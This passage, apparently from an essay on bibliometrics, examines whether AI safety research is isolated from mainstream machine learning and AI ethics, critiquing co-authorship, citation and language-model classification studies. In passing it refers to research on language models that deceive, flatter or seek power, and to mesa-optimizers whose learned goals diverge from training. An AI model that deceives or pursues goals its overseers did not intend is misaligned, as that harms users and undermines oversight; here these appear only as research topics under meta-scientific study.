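To test whether chance could explain this, Roytburg and Miller used two null models, which are artificial versions of the network without the pattern under test. One shuffles the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The other keeps each author's number of links but rewires who is linked to whom. They ran each 1,000 times and report that chance would produce such a high figure much less than 1% of the time. They don't state the chance value beside the 83.1%, but it can be estimated. Their percentages are consistent with 47% of links joining two safety authors, 36%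 joining two ethics authors and 17% joining one of each. With groups of those sizes, random links would stay inside a group about 51% of the time. The observed figure is then about 0.66 on the homophily index, but co-authorship and citation are too different to compare this with the citation figures for branches of machine learning.

That breakdown has no category for mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network and whose papers had keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned each of them to one side, because under the study's definitions a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never share a paper. The shared paper's keywords would make at least one of them a mixed author. Every link between the two groups must therefore involve a mixed author, and many of the links within each group may too. Their statement that four in five collaborations join authors "exclusively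 focused" on one field is too strong.

The labeling method also inflates the 83.1%. A joint paper adds the same keywords to each coauthor's record. If two people have two papers each in the corpus and wrote one of them together, they share about half the evidence that determines their labels, so the labels will often match even if neither person cares which field a coauthor comes from. Shuffling labels among authors removes this connection, so comparing the result with the null model makes the connection look like a preference for coauthors from the same field. A better test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels.

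Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-authorship steps separate two people. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. The figure for ethics–ethics pairs is 15.0%, so ethics authors are slightly closer to safety authors than to one another. Safety authors are more closely connected among themselves, with 23.6% of pairs linked within five steps.

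Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect safety and ethics. In the version published in July 2026, they report that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields. When the field labels are shuffled, the figure is 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect everybody, rather than from the split between safety and ethics.

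Roytburg and Miller chose to measure co-authorship rather than citations because, they argue, it shows full engagement with another person's research, whereas citations are noisy and have a direction. But the claim that AI safety is insular depends on direction, and co-authorship has none, so it cannot show which group engages less with the other. Roytburg and Miller accept that they measured social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between the groups.

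### How 95.4% of papers came to be "disengaged"

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read papers instead of counting co-authors. They took the safety papers from their own 2025 review and added work from 35 organisations and from individual researchers named in an earlier survey. About half the 3,555 papers are on safety and half on ethics. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Luna received the full text of all but 19 and gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. They used a four-point scale so that the model could not choose a middle value when it was unsure.

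| Score | Engagement with the other field | Integration of the two fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never addresses the other field as a field, even if their topics overlap | Stays within one field's way of framing problems, or treats the other field only as an opponent |
| 2 | Names or cites the other field in passing | Uses topics from both only as technical ingredients, or merely acknowledges the other field's concerns |
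| 3 | Discusses the other field's positions, or the tension between the two, as a major thread | Argues that the concerns of the two fields are connected |
| 4 | Makes the other field's positions, or the relationship, its central topic | Builds a joint framing, method or proposal that serves both |

Of the papers with full text, 95.4% scored low (1 or 2) on both scales and were classed as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 32 engage with the other field mainly to reject its approach, 72 place the concerns of both fields side by side with little discussion of the other field's positions, and 59 score high on both scales.

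A paper that cites the other field only in passing gets an engagement score of 2 and can still be classed as disengaged. The model also recorded whether each paper referred to the other field or its literature at all, and 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers did. About 87% of those safety papers and 84% of those ethics papers were still classed as disengaged. A paper that uses the other field's work heavily can score even lower than one that mentions it in passing. For example, under the model's instructions, an ethics paper that studies RLHF scores 1 unless it also addresses safety researchers' positions or the relationship between the fields.

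Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh designed the scale to find papers that take up the dispute between the two fields, and it suits that purpose. It is far too strict for measuring who reads whom, because few papers in any technical speciality discuss another speciality's positions as a major theme, and researchers who borrow a method normally just cite it. Without the same scores for, say, computer vision and language research, we can't tell whether 95.4% is high.

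Subject matter also explains part of the figure. Of the disengaged papers, 20% are about robustness and resistance to attack, while none of the 91 papers with high engagement scores are. Someone making a classifier less sensitive to tampered images has little reason to discuss ethicists' views on catastrophic risk, so a corpus with a larger share of technical papers will look more disengaged.

Errors by the model are a smaller worry. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed outside the disengaged class and 100 random disengaged ones. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them, which raised the values to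 0.68 and 0.62. These higher values are generous, since the model had influenced the human scores by then. Still, if 3% of the papers the model called disengaged were misclassified, the disengaged share would fall only from 95.4% to about 92.5%.

The safety papers are more outward-looking than the ethics papers, which does not fit the usual complaint that AI safety is insular. Safety papers refer to ethics more often than ethics papers refer to safety, and 2.1% of them score high on both scales, compared with 1.2% of ethics papers. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely to reject the other field's approach outright (1.48% against 0.34%).

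Many of the safety papers are also hard to tell from mainstream machine learning. The added organisations include Google Research, Meta and DeepMind, which publish on nearly everything in AI, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh aimed to take only safety-related work from them. They list continual learning and self-supervised learning, both standard machine learning topics, among the methods found only on the safety side. Their example of self-supervised learning is a 2023 paper co-written by David Krueger, who has criticised the forums' publishing habits, and the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun. Work like this can be entirely disengaged from AI ethics without being isolated from machine learning. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge as a limitation that, like Roytburg and Miller, they did not include LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

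### The count that is still missing

By December 2026, no published study appeared to have counted citations between AI safety papers and mainstream machine-learning papers. Muntakim and colleagues used the closest design, but they assigned papers to fields by conference, so they classed a safety paper at NeurIPS as a machine-learning paper. *Whose Safety?* (2026) has a safety category but does not analyze citations. It covers 69,290 papers from ten venues between 2020 and 2025, 76.5% of them from machine-learning venues, and compares safety with ethics research by share of papers, topics, methods and the words used for harm to people. A 2026 count of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS does not cover citations either, but its compilers name citation flow as possible future work.

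Most of the material for directly counting mainstream citations to safety papers already exists. Roytburg and Miller released their code and filtered papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh released their annotated dataset. A researcher could return to the 102,329 conference papers, keep the mainstream ones, and look up their reference lists in Semantic Scholar, as Muntakim and colleagues did for their corpus. Papers that Roytburg and Miller's keywords classify as pure safety make up 2.8% of that collection. If mainstream papers cited them at 0.38 times the chance rate, as machine learning papers do with language research, about 11 of every 1,000 mainstream citations would go to safety papers. At 0.1 times the chance rate, about 3 would.

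The result would depend on the keywords, which include "interpretability", "explainability" and "out-of-distribution", terms that mainstream authors also use in work unrelated to catastrophic risk. It would also cover only safety researchers who publish at these conferences. A low figure would be strong evidence of isolation, since these are the safety papers mainstream authors are most likely to come across, but a high one would not rule out isolation among researchers who publish mainly on forums.

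## How does the choice of papers change the answer?

Some people compile lists of AI safety papers by starting from papers they already know and following citations outward. A study of isolation counts those same links, so using such a list partly determines the result in advance. Others sort papers by subject, which avoids the circularity but includes many authors who have little to do with the community that critics call isolated.

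### Collecting papers by following citations

Researchers call the first method snowballing or citation searching. In *Guidance on terminology, application, and reporting of citation searching*, Hirt, Nordhausen and colleagues (2024) standardised its vocabulary with the help of 27 experts. The papers a compiler starts from are called seed references. Backward searching examines the works the seeds cite, and forward searching finds later works that cite the seeds.

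In *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong post, Corm (2026) announced a database of the field that he built by forward searching. He first asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find as many AI safety papers as it could and add any existing lists, which gave about 350 papers. He then gathered the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them. Claude confidently classified about 3,000 of these as AI safety papers, and read, summarised and tagged them. The finished database held close to 4,000 papers.

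Corm's goal was to help researchers find relevant papers and datasets, and the design suits that goal. The resulting corpus would be a poor one for measuring isolation, because every paper that entered through the citation search had to cite at least three of the starting papers. If the starting papers are all safety papers, a paper with 40 references has a within-field share of at least 7.5%, and one with 20 references has at least 15%.

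Those minimums are well below the 40% within-field share of an average broad field. The larger distortion comes from the papers that the rule excludes. Suppose half of all safety papers are inward-looking and half outward-looking, and each has 40 references. The inward-looking papers cite an average of 20 safety papers, and the outward-looking ones cite 4. In both halves, one in five of the safety papers cited is on the starting list. If each reference is an independent draw, 78% of the inward-looking papers cite three or more starting papers, but fewer than 5% of the outward-looking ones do. The true within-field share is 30%, but it is about 49% among the papers that the rule admits, because 94% of those papers are inward-looking.

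An incomplete list also causes errors in the other direction. A reference is counted as a safety reference only if the cited paper is on the list, so citations to missing safety papers are counted as citations to mainstream work. When a missing safety paper cites a listed one, that citation is counted as outside interest. Nobody can tell which error is larger without knowing which papers are missing.

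Corm says that the database leans towards its starting papers and underrepresents blog posts and anything without an arXiv version. Readers soon found that it had nothing from Distill, an online journal known for its interpretability articles, and lacked two papers from the website where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes.

The usual defence of snowballing assumes part of what a study of isolation is meant to find out. According to *Guidelines for the Search Strategy to Update Systematic Literature Reviews* (2020), the method works because a paper that contributes to a research area ought to cite an earlier review of the area or at least one study from that review. Someone who wants to find every study on a topic can reasonably assume this, but a study of isolation should also be able to find safety papers by authors who have read none of the safety literature.

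The same guidelines stress that the result depends on the quality of the seeds, and studies in other fields show that different collection methods find different papers. *Successful Combination of Database Search and Snowballing for Identification of Primary Studies* (2023) repeated an earlier literature review by snowballing from nine articles. It found 43 relevant articles and another ten borderline ones, while the original review had listed 33. Hirt and colleagues cite an audit of one review in which backward searching found 44% of the included studies, keyword searching 25% and forward searching 7%. In their own review of methods, backward searching found 28%, keyword searching 52% and forward searching 12%. Forward searching, the only kind Corm used, found the least both times, but neither review was about AI, so the percentages may not apply to AI papers.

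Citation clusters are the extreme case of this circularity. An algorithm forms them by grouping papers closely linked by citations, so a researcher who takes one cluster as "the safety field" has chosen papers that cite one another heavily. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, also warns in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* that such clusters do not correspond neatly to topics.

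We may learn more about outside readers from the papers Corm discarded than from the ones he kept. About 5,000 papers cited at least three of the starting papers, but Claude was not confident that they were about safety. Together they cite the some 350 starting papers at least 15,000 times, and this rule places all their authors outside the field. However, some of the 5,000 must be borderline safety papers, and the starting list probably contains many famous papers because it is made up of ones that a language model readily names. The 15,000 citations are therefore weak evidence about whether the mainstream reads ordinary safety work.

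### Sorting papers by subject

Papers can be chosen by subject instead of by citations, but the answer then depends heavily on how the subject is defined. *AI safety* (2020), an early quantitative survey, searched for eleven areas that included AI ethics, AI policy, fairness and privacy. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, defines safety research as work that tries to make AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. This definition, from *How we define AI safety*, covers robustness, explainability, bias and testing but leaves out most work on privacy.

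ETO also excludes research agendas, and it considers papers less likely to qualify if they mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later research. By these criteria, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems for others to work on, might not count as a safety paper. ETO developed a classifier using sample articles that CSET staff had labelled by hand, then ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its collection. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research, and notes that the classifier sometimes produces false positives.

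The conference tracker *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) is narrower. Its compilers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. There were four classes: AI safety in the sense of frontier systems and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model placed 2,328 papers in the first class, where interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers. Explainable AI, a closely related subject, belongs to the second class, and the compilers call this boundary "inherently fuzzy".

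| Compiler | Rule for a safety paper | Papers searched | Safety papers | Part of papers searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Classifier for a broad definition | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety keywords without ethics keywords, then a language model | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Language model reads title and abstract | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
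| Corm | Citations to starting papers, then a language model | No fixed set, papers since 2020 | close to 4,000 | unknown |

For 2020–2025, the years both conference counts cover, the tracker's figure is 3.2%, close to Roytburg and Miller's 2.8%. Corpora of similar size can still contain different papers. Roytburg and Miller's keywords include "explainability", so a paper on explaining image classifiers could count as a safety paper in their corpus but fall into the tracker's second class. Every citation to that paper would then be classified differently too.

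In the tracker, safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 (9 of 2,701) to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979, before that year's NeurIPS). Three-quarters of the 2,328 safety papers date from 2025 or 2026, so most have had little time to collect citations.

Safety's share of the corpus has grown so fast that a single baseline for the whole period can be badly misleading. Suppose that 1% of the citations from 2024 mainstream papers to other papers in this corpus go to safety papers. The propensity is 0.24 if the baseline is safety's share of the whole corpus (4.2%), but about 1.05 if the baseline is its share of papers from 2023 or earlier (0.95%), which are most of what an author could cite in 2024.

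### Who writes safety papers now

The tracker's compilers also looked for ties between safety papers and organisations that specialise in safety. They searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The list includes MATS, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a mention.

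In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a visible link to one of the safety organisations. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the compilers could obtain, 150 (16%) had one. The compilers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, which would raise the figure only to about 17%. The safety organisations publish far more than they did in 2019, but researchers with no visible link to them now write most of the safety papers at the three main conferences.

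A study that chooses papers by subject would therefore mostly measure the citation habits of those other researchers, not of the organisations and forums the critics mean.

Classifying papers by organisation instead of subject would move the 804 papers without a tie to the mainstream side. Their citations of Anthropic papers would then count as mainstream interest in safety research, whereas the subject rule counts them as citations within the field. Neither rule is wrong, but classifying by organisation is closer to what people mean when they complain about a closed community.

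Some people would select papers by quality or motive. Corm thinks most papers in his database are not substantive and that the vast majority come from people playing an academic game to collect citations and get good jobs. Removing those papers would leave mostly work from the specialised organisations, and the field would probably look more closed. The tracker's compilers wanted to score papers for their relevance to existential risk, but they found that language models judge this poorly and that people sometimes disagree about it too.

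None of this shows whom the 804 papers cite. A university group that studies jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training) might rely on reports from the safety organisations, on older computer security research, or mainly on other universities' jailbreaking papers. The lack of a tie also does not prove distance from the community, because acknowledgements record money and help, and a researcher who reads the Alignment Forum every day may have no reason to mention it. The count also leaves out anything that never reached a conference, including nearly all work on some topics prominent on the forums.

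### Twenty papers that change the result

Including or excluding a few highly cited papers can also change the answer more than any other decision about the corpus. ETO found that the average safety article had received 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. This suggests that safety research is not neglected, although a few famous papers may be raising its average, as in other fields.

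According to ETO's *AI safety* page, authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles in 2019–2024, with an average of 48.1 citations each. Of these, 1,643 were top-cited, averaging 235.3 citations. ETO's *Documentation* defines top-cited articles as the most-cited 10% for their year. The top-cited articles were therefore 14% of the total but received about 68% of the citations, and the rest averaged about 18 each. ETO does not say where the citations came from, so the figures cannot show whether mainstream authors are especially drawn to the top-cited articles.

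Whether a few landmark papers count as safety papers can greatly change the share of safety citations that come from mainstream authors. In an invented corpus, safety papers receive 60,000 citations, two-thirds of them to 20 landmark papers. Mainstream authors supply 90% of the landmarks' citations but only 40% of the others'. The mainstream share is therefore about 73% if the landmarks count as safety papers and 40% if they don't, with the labels of the citing papers unchanged.

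| Safety papers counted | Citations received | From the mainstream | Mainstream share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 landmarks | 40,000 | 36,000 | 90% |
| All the others | 20,000 | 8,000 | 40% |
| Both together | 60,000 | 44,000 | 73% |

The mainstream supplies nearly three-quarters of the citations the field receives, but only 40% when the landmarks are excluded. The share drops because the landmarks are heavily cited and an unusually large share of their citations comes from the mainstream. If the mainstream had supplied 40% of the landmarks' citations too, removing those papers would not have changed the share.

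The effect on propensity is larger. If mainstream papers make 2 million citations in this corpus and safety papers are 4% of it, propensity falls from 0.55 with the landmarks to 0.10 without them, which is low enough to count as isolation. The result would then depend on whether 20 papers, such as the ones that introduced RLHF, are labeled as safety research.

A single paper can greatly change an average citation score. The Leiden Ranking, which compares 500 universities by their publications, placed the University of Göttingen second, with a field-adjusted average of 2.04. According to *The substantive and practical significance of citation impact differences between institutions* (2014), leaving out one extremely cited publication would have lowered the score to 1.09 and the rank to 219th.

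*The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (Waltman, Calero-Medina and colleagues, 2012) describes two measures that would suit AI safety. One is the share of a university's papers that rank among the 10% most cited of their field and year, which a single famous paper can hardly change. The other is a stability interval, which shows how sensitive a score is to changes in the set of publications. A study could report how many safety papers are among the 10% that mainstream authors cite most, and how much the citation propensity changes when the study repeatedly redraws the list of safety papers at random.

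Excluding the landmark papers does not give the true figure either, because any field loses most of its citations from other fields without its most popular papers. The comparison is fair only if the study removes the same proportion of top papers from the benchmark field, such as vision or language research.

### What a careful study would report

Snowballed corpora need the most documentation. *PRISMA-S*, a reporting standard for literature searches, asks researchers to name the base articles and the database they used for citation searching. The *TARCiS Checklist for Terminology and Reporting of Citation Searching* also asks them to report how they removed duplicates and screened results, and how many results they found. A study of isolation should also repeat its count without references to the starting papers. This removes the citations that snowballing guarantees, but it does not correct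 the bias in which papers were selected. In the earlier example with two kinds of safety paper, the recount would still give a within-field share of 42%, compared with a true share of 26% on the same basis.

A second corpus chosen without citations is therefore the better test. It could come from a classifier or a curated list such as Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers blog posts as well as papers. Arb Research admits that the review mostly captures work on problems that one can already write a paper about, so a curated list also has gaps, but they differ from the gaps in a corpus chosen by citations.

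The main way to check a classified corpus is to have people read a sample of both the accepted and the rejected papers. Even a small error rate matters when safety papers are rare. If the tracker's language model had mistaken 1% of the roughly 53,500 other conference papers for safety papers, about 535 of its 2,328 safety papers, or 23%, would be ordinary machine-learning research. Those papers would cite and be cited by mainstream work, making the safety field look more open than it is. The tracker's post doesn't include a measured error rate, but its compilers published the instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper, so others could estimate one.

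The tracker also scores each safety paper on a seven-point scale for how centrally it addresses safety. A citation study could repeat its count with only the more central papers to see whether the mainstream's propensity to cite them falls. It should also report yearly results separately for papers with and without a tie to a safety organisation, because their proportions changed so much between 2019 and 2026. Otherwise the within-field share could rise or fall just because one group grew faster, even if no author in either group changed what they cite.

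## What do AI safety papers cite?

The reference lists of safety papers are the best evidence of whether safety researchers read mainstream machine learning work. No published study appears to report what share of AI safety papers' citations go to other safety papers. The closest source is a 2022 dataset that includes alignment papers and the papers they cite.

### Level-0 and level-1 papers

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) compiled 707 arXiv preprints on AI alignment for *Understanding AI alignment research*, which aimed to help newcomers find their way around the field. They started from a 2020 bibliography, added papers from two other reading lists, a newsletter and their own searches, and removed anything that was not about alignment. They called these preprints level-0. They then collected the 1,679 other arXiv papers that level-0 papers cited, and called them level-1.

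Alignment papers therefore do cite work from outside their own list, with about 2.4 distinct outside papers cited for every alignment paper. Calculating the within-field share, however, requires a count of citations, which Kirchner and colleagues do not report. If each alignment paper had 20 arXiv references, there would be 14,140 citations in all, and the outside papers could account for as few as 12% of them or for nearly all, depending on how often each was cited.

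Level-1 also differs from mainstream machine learning because an alignment paper that the reading lists missed becomes level-1 as soon as a level-0 paper cites it. The opposite error, counting mainstream papers as alignment research, probably matters more. Kirchner and colleagues sorted their alignment articles into five topics, and the most prolific authors in one topic were Sergey Levine, with 55 articles, and Pieter Abbeel, with 34. Both are best known for robot learning, and many other compilers would class much of their work as mainstream. This dataset counts a citation to one of those papers as a citation within alignment research.

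Kirchner and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell the two levels apart. A language model called SPECTER converted each title and abstract into 768 numbers, and a simple statistical model (logistic regression) trained on 80% of the papers turned those numbers into a score. On the other 20%, the classifier reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75, meaning that a randomly chosen level-0 paper had a 75% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen level-1 paper. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. AUC is more informative than accuracy here because a program that always answered "level-1" would be right for 70% of the papers.

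The classifier gave the outside paper the higher score in one pair out of four. It reliably rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics. When Kirchner and colleagues ran it on arXiv's artificial intelligence section, it picked out 4,621 further papers as relevant to alignment, more than six times the number they had started with. The abstracts of alignment papers seem fairly similar to those of the AI papers they cite.

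The SPECTER scores are evidence of shared subject matter, but they show little about what alignment authors read. Every level-1 paper is in the dataset because an alignment author cited it, so the dataset can't show how much relevant work alignment authors overlooked. SPECTER was also trained partly on citation links, so its scores don't measure subject matter alone.

### Four reference lists sorted by hand

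A hand count of the reference lists in four openly available papers illustrates what AI safety papers cite. The papers differ in date and type, but they are not a representative sample.

- Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, review existing research and propose experiments on five problems.
- Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, set out a research programme for training AI systems on a reward learned from users' feedback.
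- Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, offer a theoretical analysis without experiments.
- Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report experiments in which AI agents devise training methods to reduce faults such as deception and flattery in small language models.

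Works fall into four classes. The first is safety research, which mainly concerns the dangers of very capable AI or keeping AI systems from acting against the intentions of the people who build or use them. This includes work on jailbreaking. The second is all other machine learning, including older lines of work such as adversarial images, safe exploration (letting a system learn by trial and error without doing damage), formal verification, fairness and privacy. The third is other academic fields. The fourth is anything that exists only as a web page, such as a forum post, a blog, an open letter or a code repository. Technical reports count as papers.

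| Paper | Safety research | Other machine learning | Other fields | Posts and web pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | 24 (14%) | 98 (58%) | 39 (23%) | 9 (5%) | 170 |
| Leike and colleagues | 44 (24%) | 124 (67%) | 6 (3%) | 11 (6%) | 185 |
| Hubinger and colleagues | 11 (31%) | 14 (40%) | 2 (6%) | 8 (23%) | 35 |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 (45%) | 28 (42%) | 1 (2%) | 7 (11%) | 66 |

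In all four papers, at least 40% of the references are to mainstream machine learning. By comparison, Hélène Draux described computational chemistry, with a share below 10%, as "far removed" from AI. Another reader would classify a few entries in each of the two long lists differently, but not enough to change the overall result.

The within-field share depends much more on the rule. All eight web pages cited in the paper by Hubinger and colleagues are safety writing, as are five of the seven cited in the paper by Chen and colleagues. The table below adds these pages to the safety papers, then applies a broader rule that also counts work on adversarial attacks, safe exploration, formal verification, bias, privacy, hallucination (a model stating things its sources do not support) and uncertainty.

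| Paper | Safety papers only | With safety posts | Broader rule, with posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | 14% | 17% | about 30% |
| Leike and colleagues | 24% | 28% | about 40% |
| Hubinger and colleagues | 31% | 54% | 66% |
| Chen and colleagues | 45% | 53% | 71% |

For whole reference lists, the average broad field has a within-field share of 40%, and machine translation has 66%. Under the first two rules, the four papers look ordinary for a speciality. Under the broader rule, the 2019 paper matches machine translation, and the 2026 paper, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is above the two-thirds mark that would suggest isolation. But the broader rule raises the 2026 paper's share by counting 12 references on bias, privacy, hallucination and uncertainty as safety research. Much of that work comes from language researchers and appeared at their conferences, so the paper looks more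 inward under this rule because it cites mainstream work that the rule reclassifies.

The share of references that are safety papers rises with each later paper, but this doesn't show that safety authors have become more inward-looking. In 2016, there was little safety research to cite. Amodei and colleagues say they review earlier work at length on safe exploration and on changes between training and use, which already had a sizeable literature, and explore more freely on reward hacking and side effects, which did not. By 2026, several public benchmarks existed for each of the faults Chen and colleagues studied. The four papers also differ in length and purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the 2016 paper as a survey of 170 papers, a format that tends to produce a broad list of references.

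None of the four papers represents the researchers critics most have in mind. The 2016, 2018 and 2026 papers all have authors at large AI companies. The paper by Hubinger and colleagues, which had support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, comes closest to the forums. It has the lowest share of mainstream citations and the highest share of citations to posts and web pages. One paper can't establish a pattern, but this result would fit David Krueger's view that safety researchers at companies and in universities behave differently from everybody else.

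### Borrowing tools and engaging with ideas

Theoretical and empirical safety papers seem to use mainstream work differently, even when they cite it about equally often. Mainstream work makes up 40% of the references in Hubinger et al. and 42% in Chen et al.

Hubinger and colleagues ask what happens when training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which they call a mesa-optimizer. They worry that its goal may differ from the one it was trained on. In one of their examples, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors, it might look for red objects instead. They support part of this argument with mainstream machine learning research, citing experiments in which networks learned optimization procedures. They identify meta-learning (training systems to learn) as the existing research that comes closest to producing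 mesa-optimizers. They also discuss whether formal verification could detect the problem, and conclude that nobody has a formal definition of optimization to verify.

Chen and colleagues cite mainstream machine learning mostly for research tools. Their paper has 16 mainstream references, not counting 12 on bias, privacy, hallucination and uncertainty. Eight describe language models or the procedures used to train them, and six are datasets or benchmarks. The other two are a paper on predicting the outcomes of AI experiments and the paper that introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

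Counting references understates how much a safety paper can depend on a single source. The DPO paper is one of 66 entries in Chen and colleagues' reference list, but 95% of the methods that the AI agents proposed for reducing power-seeking used preference optimization, mostly DPO. In a count, the DPO paper has the same weight as a benchmark that Chen and colleagues used to check that a model could still do arithmetic.

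The two earlier papers engage more with mainstream ideas. Amodei and colleagues discuss empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence its surroundings. Researchers often reward agents for increasing their empowerment because this makes them explore. Amodei and colleagues consider penalising empowerment instead, to discourage agents from causing damage, but explain why this would fail. An agent that can press a button to cut power to a million houses gains at most one bit of empowerment from the button, because it can only choose whether to press it. Leike and colleagues cite BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, as an objective that does not match what people want and gives poor results when a system optimises it directly.

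Citing mainstream methods and datasets is weak evidence that safety papers engage with mainstream ideas, but strong evidence that the two fields aren't completely separate, because researchers must know mainstream work well enough to choose a model, training method and test from it. Mainstream papers also cite many papers only for their tools, so a fair test would compare safety papers with ordinary language-modelling papers from the same year. Nobody seems to have done this.

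### Rediscovering and renaming

Safety papers that cite many mainstream papers can still face the complaint that they miss the outside work closest to their own. The LessWrong post *Alignment Gaps* covers four alignment topics and points to academic research on each. It argues that neglecting this research is bad because researchers lose the chance to build on existing science, fail to credit the people who did the work first, and may reinvent what already exists.

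In one of its cases, *Alignment Gaps* argues that *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* uses some insights from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, but then dismisses the field as inadequate. *Alignment Gaps* also faults the paper for not engaging with established research on reasoning with preferences, or on value-based argumentation, which models how arguments gain force from the values they promote. A citation count would make the paper appear outward-looking because it cites another field, but would not detect the works it leaves out.

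One reply is that critics expect papers to cite too much. A paper on human psychology does not need a paragraph on mice, even though psychologists should know that research on mice exists. Similarly, a paper on the inner workings of deep neural networks may reasonably leave out work on interpreting decision trees, which are much simpler models. On this view, work on preferences is harder to criticize for its omissions, because aligning a chatbot is closer to engineering than to science, and engineers can reasonably ignore theories that do not help them build anything.

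This reply is persuasive for distant topics but weaker for the human-values paper. That paper discusses social choice theory and rejects it as inadequate, so readers could expect it to consider neighbouring alternatives too. It would also help to know whether mainstream papers on training models with human preferences cite value-based argumentation. If they rarely do, the neglect is common to machine learning and is weak evidence about AI safety in particular.

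Some apparent rediscoveries are extensions of earlier work. The AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant developed a theory of cause and effect called finite factored sets. Critics have said it ignores the standard theory, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Garrabrant's defenders answer that he explicitly built on Pearl's work and aimed to answer questions that Pearl's framework handles badly.

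New terms probably reduce the citations that safety papers receive more than the citations they make. Hubinger and colleagues describe "mesa-optimization" as a neologism, and their glossary defines more than a dozen other terms. They do connect the new terms to old ones, explaining, for instance, that a "pseudo-aligned" model is a special case of a model that fails under distributional shift, the standard term for a change between training data and later conditions. A reader of their paper can follow the connection, but a mainstream researcher who searches only for the standard term may never find later work that uses the new one.

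Safety researchers may leave out some mainstream work because they don't know it, but the evidence for this is weak. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which safety researchers were less familiar than the others with concepts from empirical machine learning, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields, a classic type of probability model. The gap was small, and only about ten respondents (9%) were safety researchers.

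Lack of time and weak incentives seem more likely causes. Transformer reports that writing papers strongly puts off safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon. A literature review is among the slower parts of writing a paper, and forum authors can skip it because no referee will ask for one. The amount of literature is also daunting. *Unintentional AI safety research*, another LessWrong post, notes that AI researchers produced hundreds of thousands of English-language publications between 2010 and 2020, or over a million including Chinese-language papers. It proposes systematically searching mainstream papers for results that bear on safety, even if the work was not meant to. The post concedes that the field may not have missed anything important yet. Such a search would help to measure rediscovery, because researchers could list the mainstream results on a topic and then check how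 many safety papers on that topic cite them.

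## Who cites AI safety papers?

Critics also charge that mainstream researchers ignore AI safety. Citations to safety papers are harder to study than the papers' own reference lists, because finding the citing works takes a database of the whole literature, and someone must then assign each work to a field. Instead of a count by field, the existing evidence consists of studies that group papers by their citation links and figures for the average number of citations per paper.

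### A search of the citation map

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), the most detailed study of citation links, is now several years old. It used the Map of Science, in which Toner and Acharya's employer, CSET, had sorted scholarly publications into citation clusters. The map drew on arXiv and five other databases, so it included preprints as well as published papers, but none of the six sources was a forum. Toner and Acharya used a four-step process to find the clusters where safety research was concentrated.

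1. They took three overviews of safety research, one of them from DeepMind, and chose keywords for robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, a system works out its goal from people's behaviour or feedback instead of receiving a fixed goal from its designers. The keywords included "adversarial example", "human feedback" and "superintelligence". They left out "distributional shift" because authors use it all over machine learning.
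2. They listed every cluster in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least 50% were AI papers. This gave 42 clusters.
3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers from each cluster and dropped those mainly about other topics, such as spelling correction or electronic health records. This left 13.
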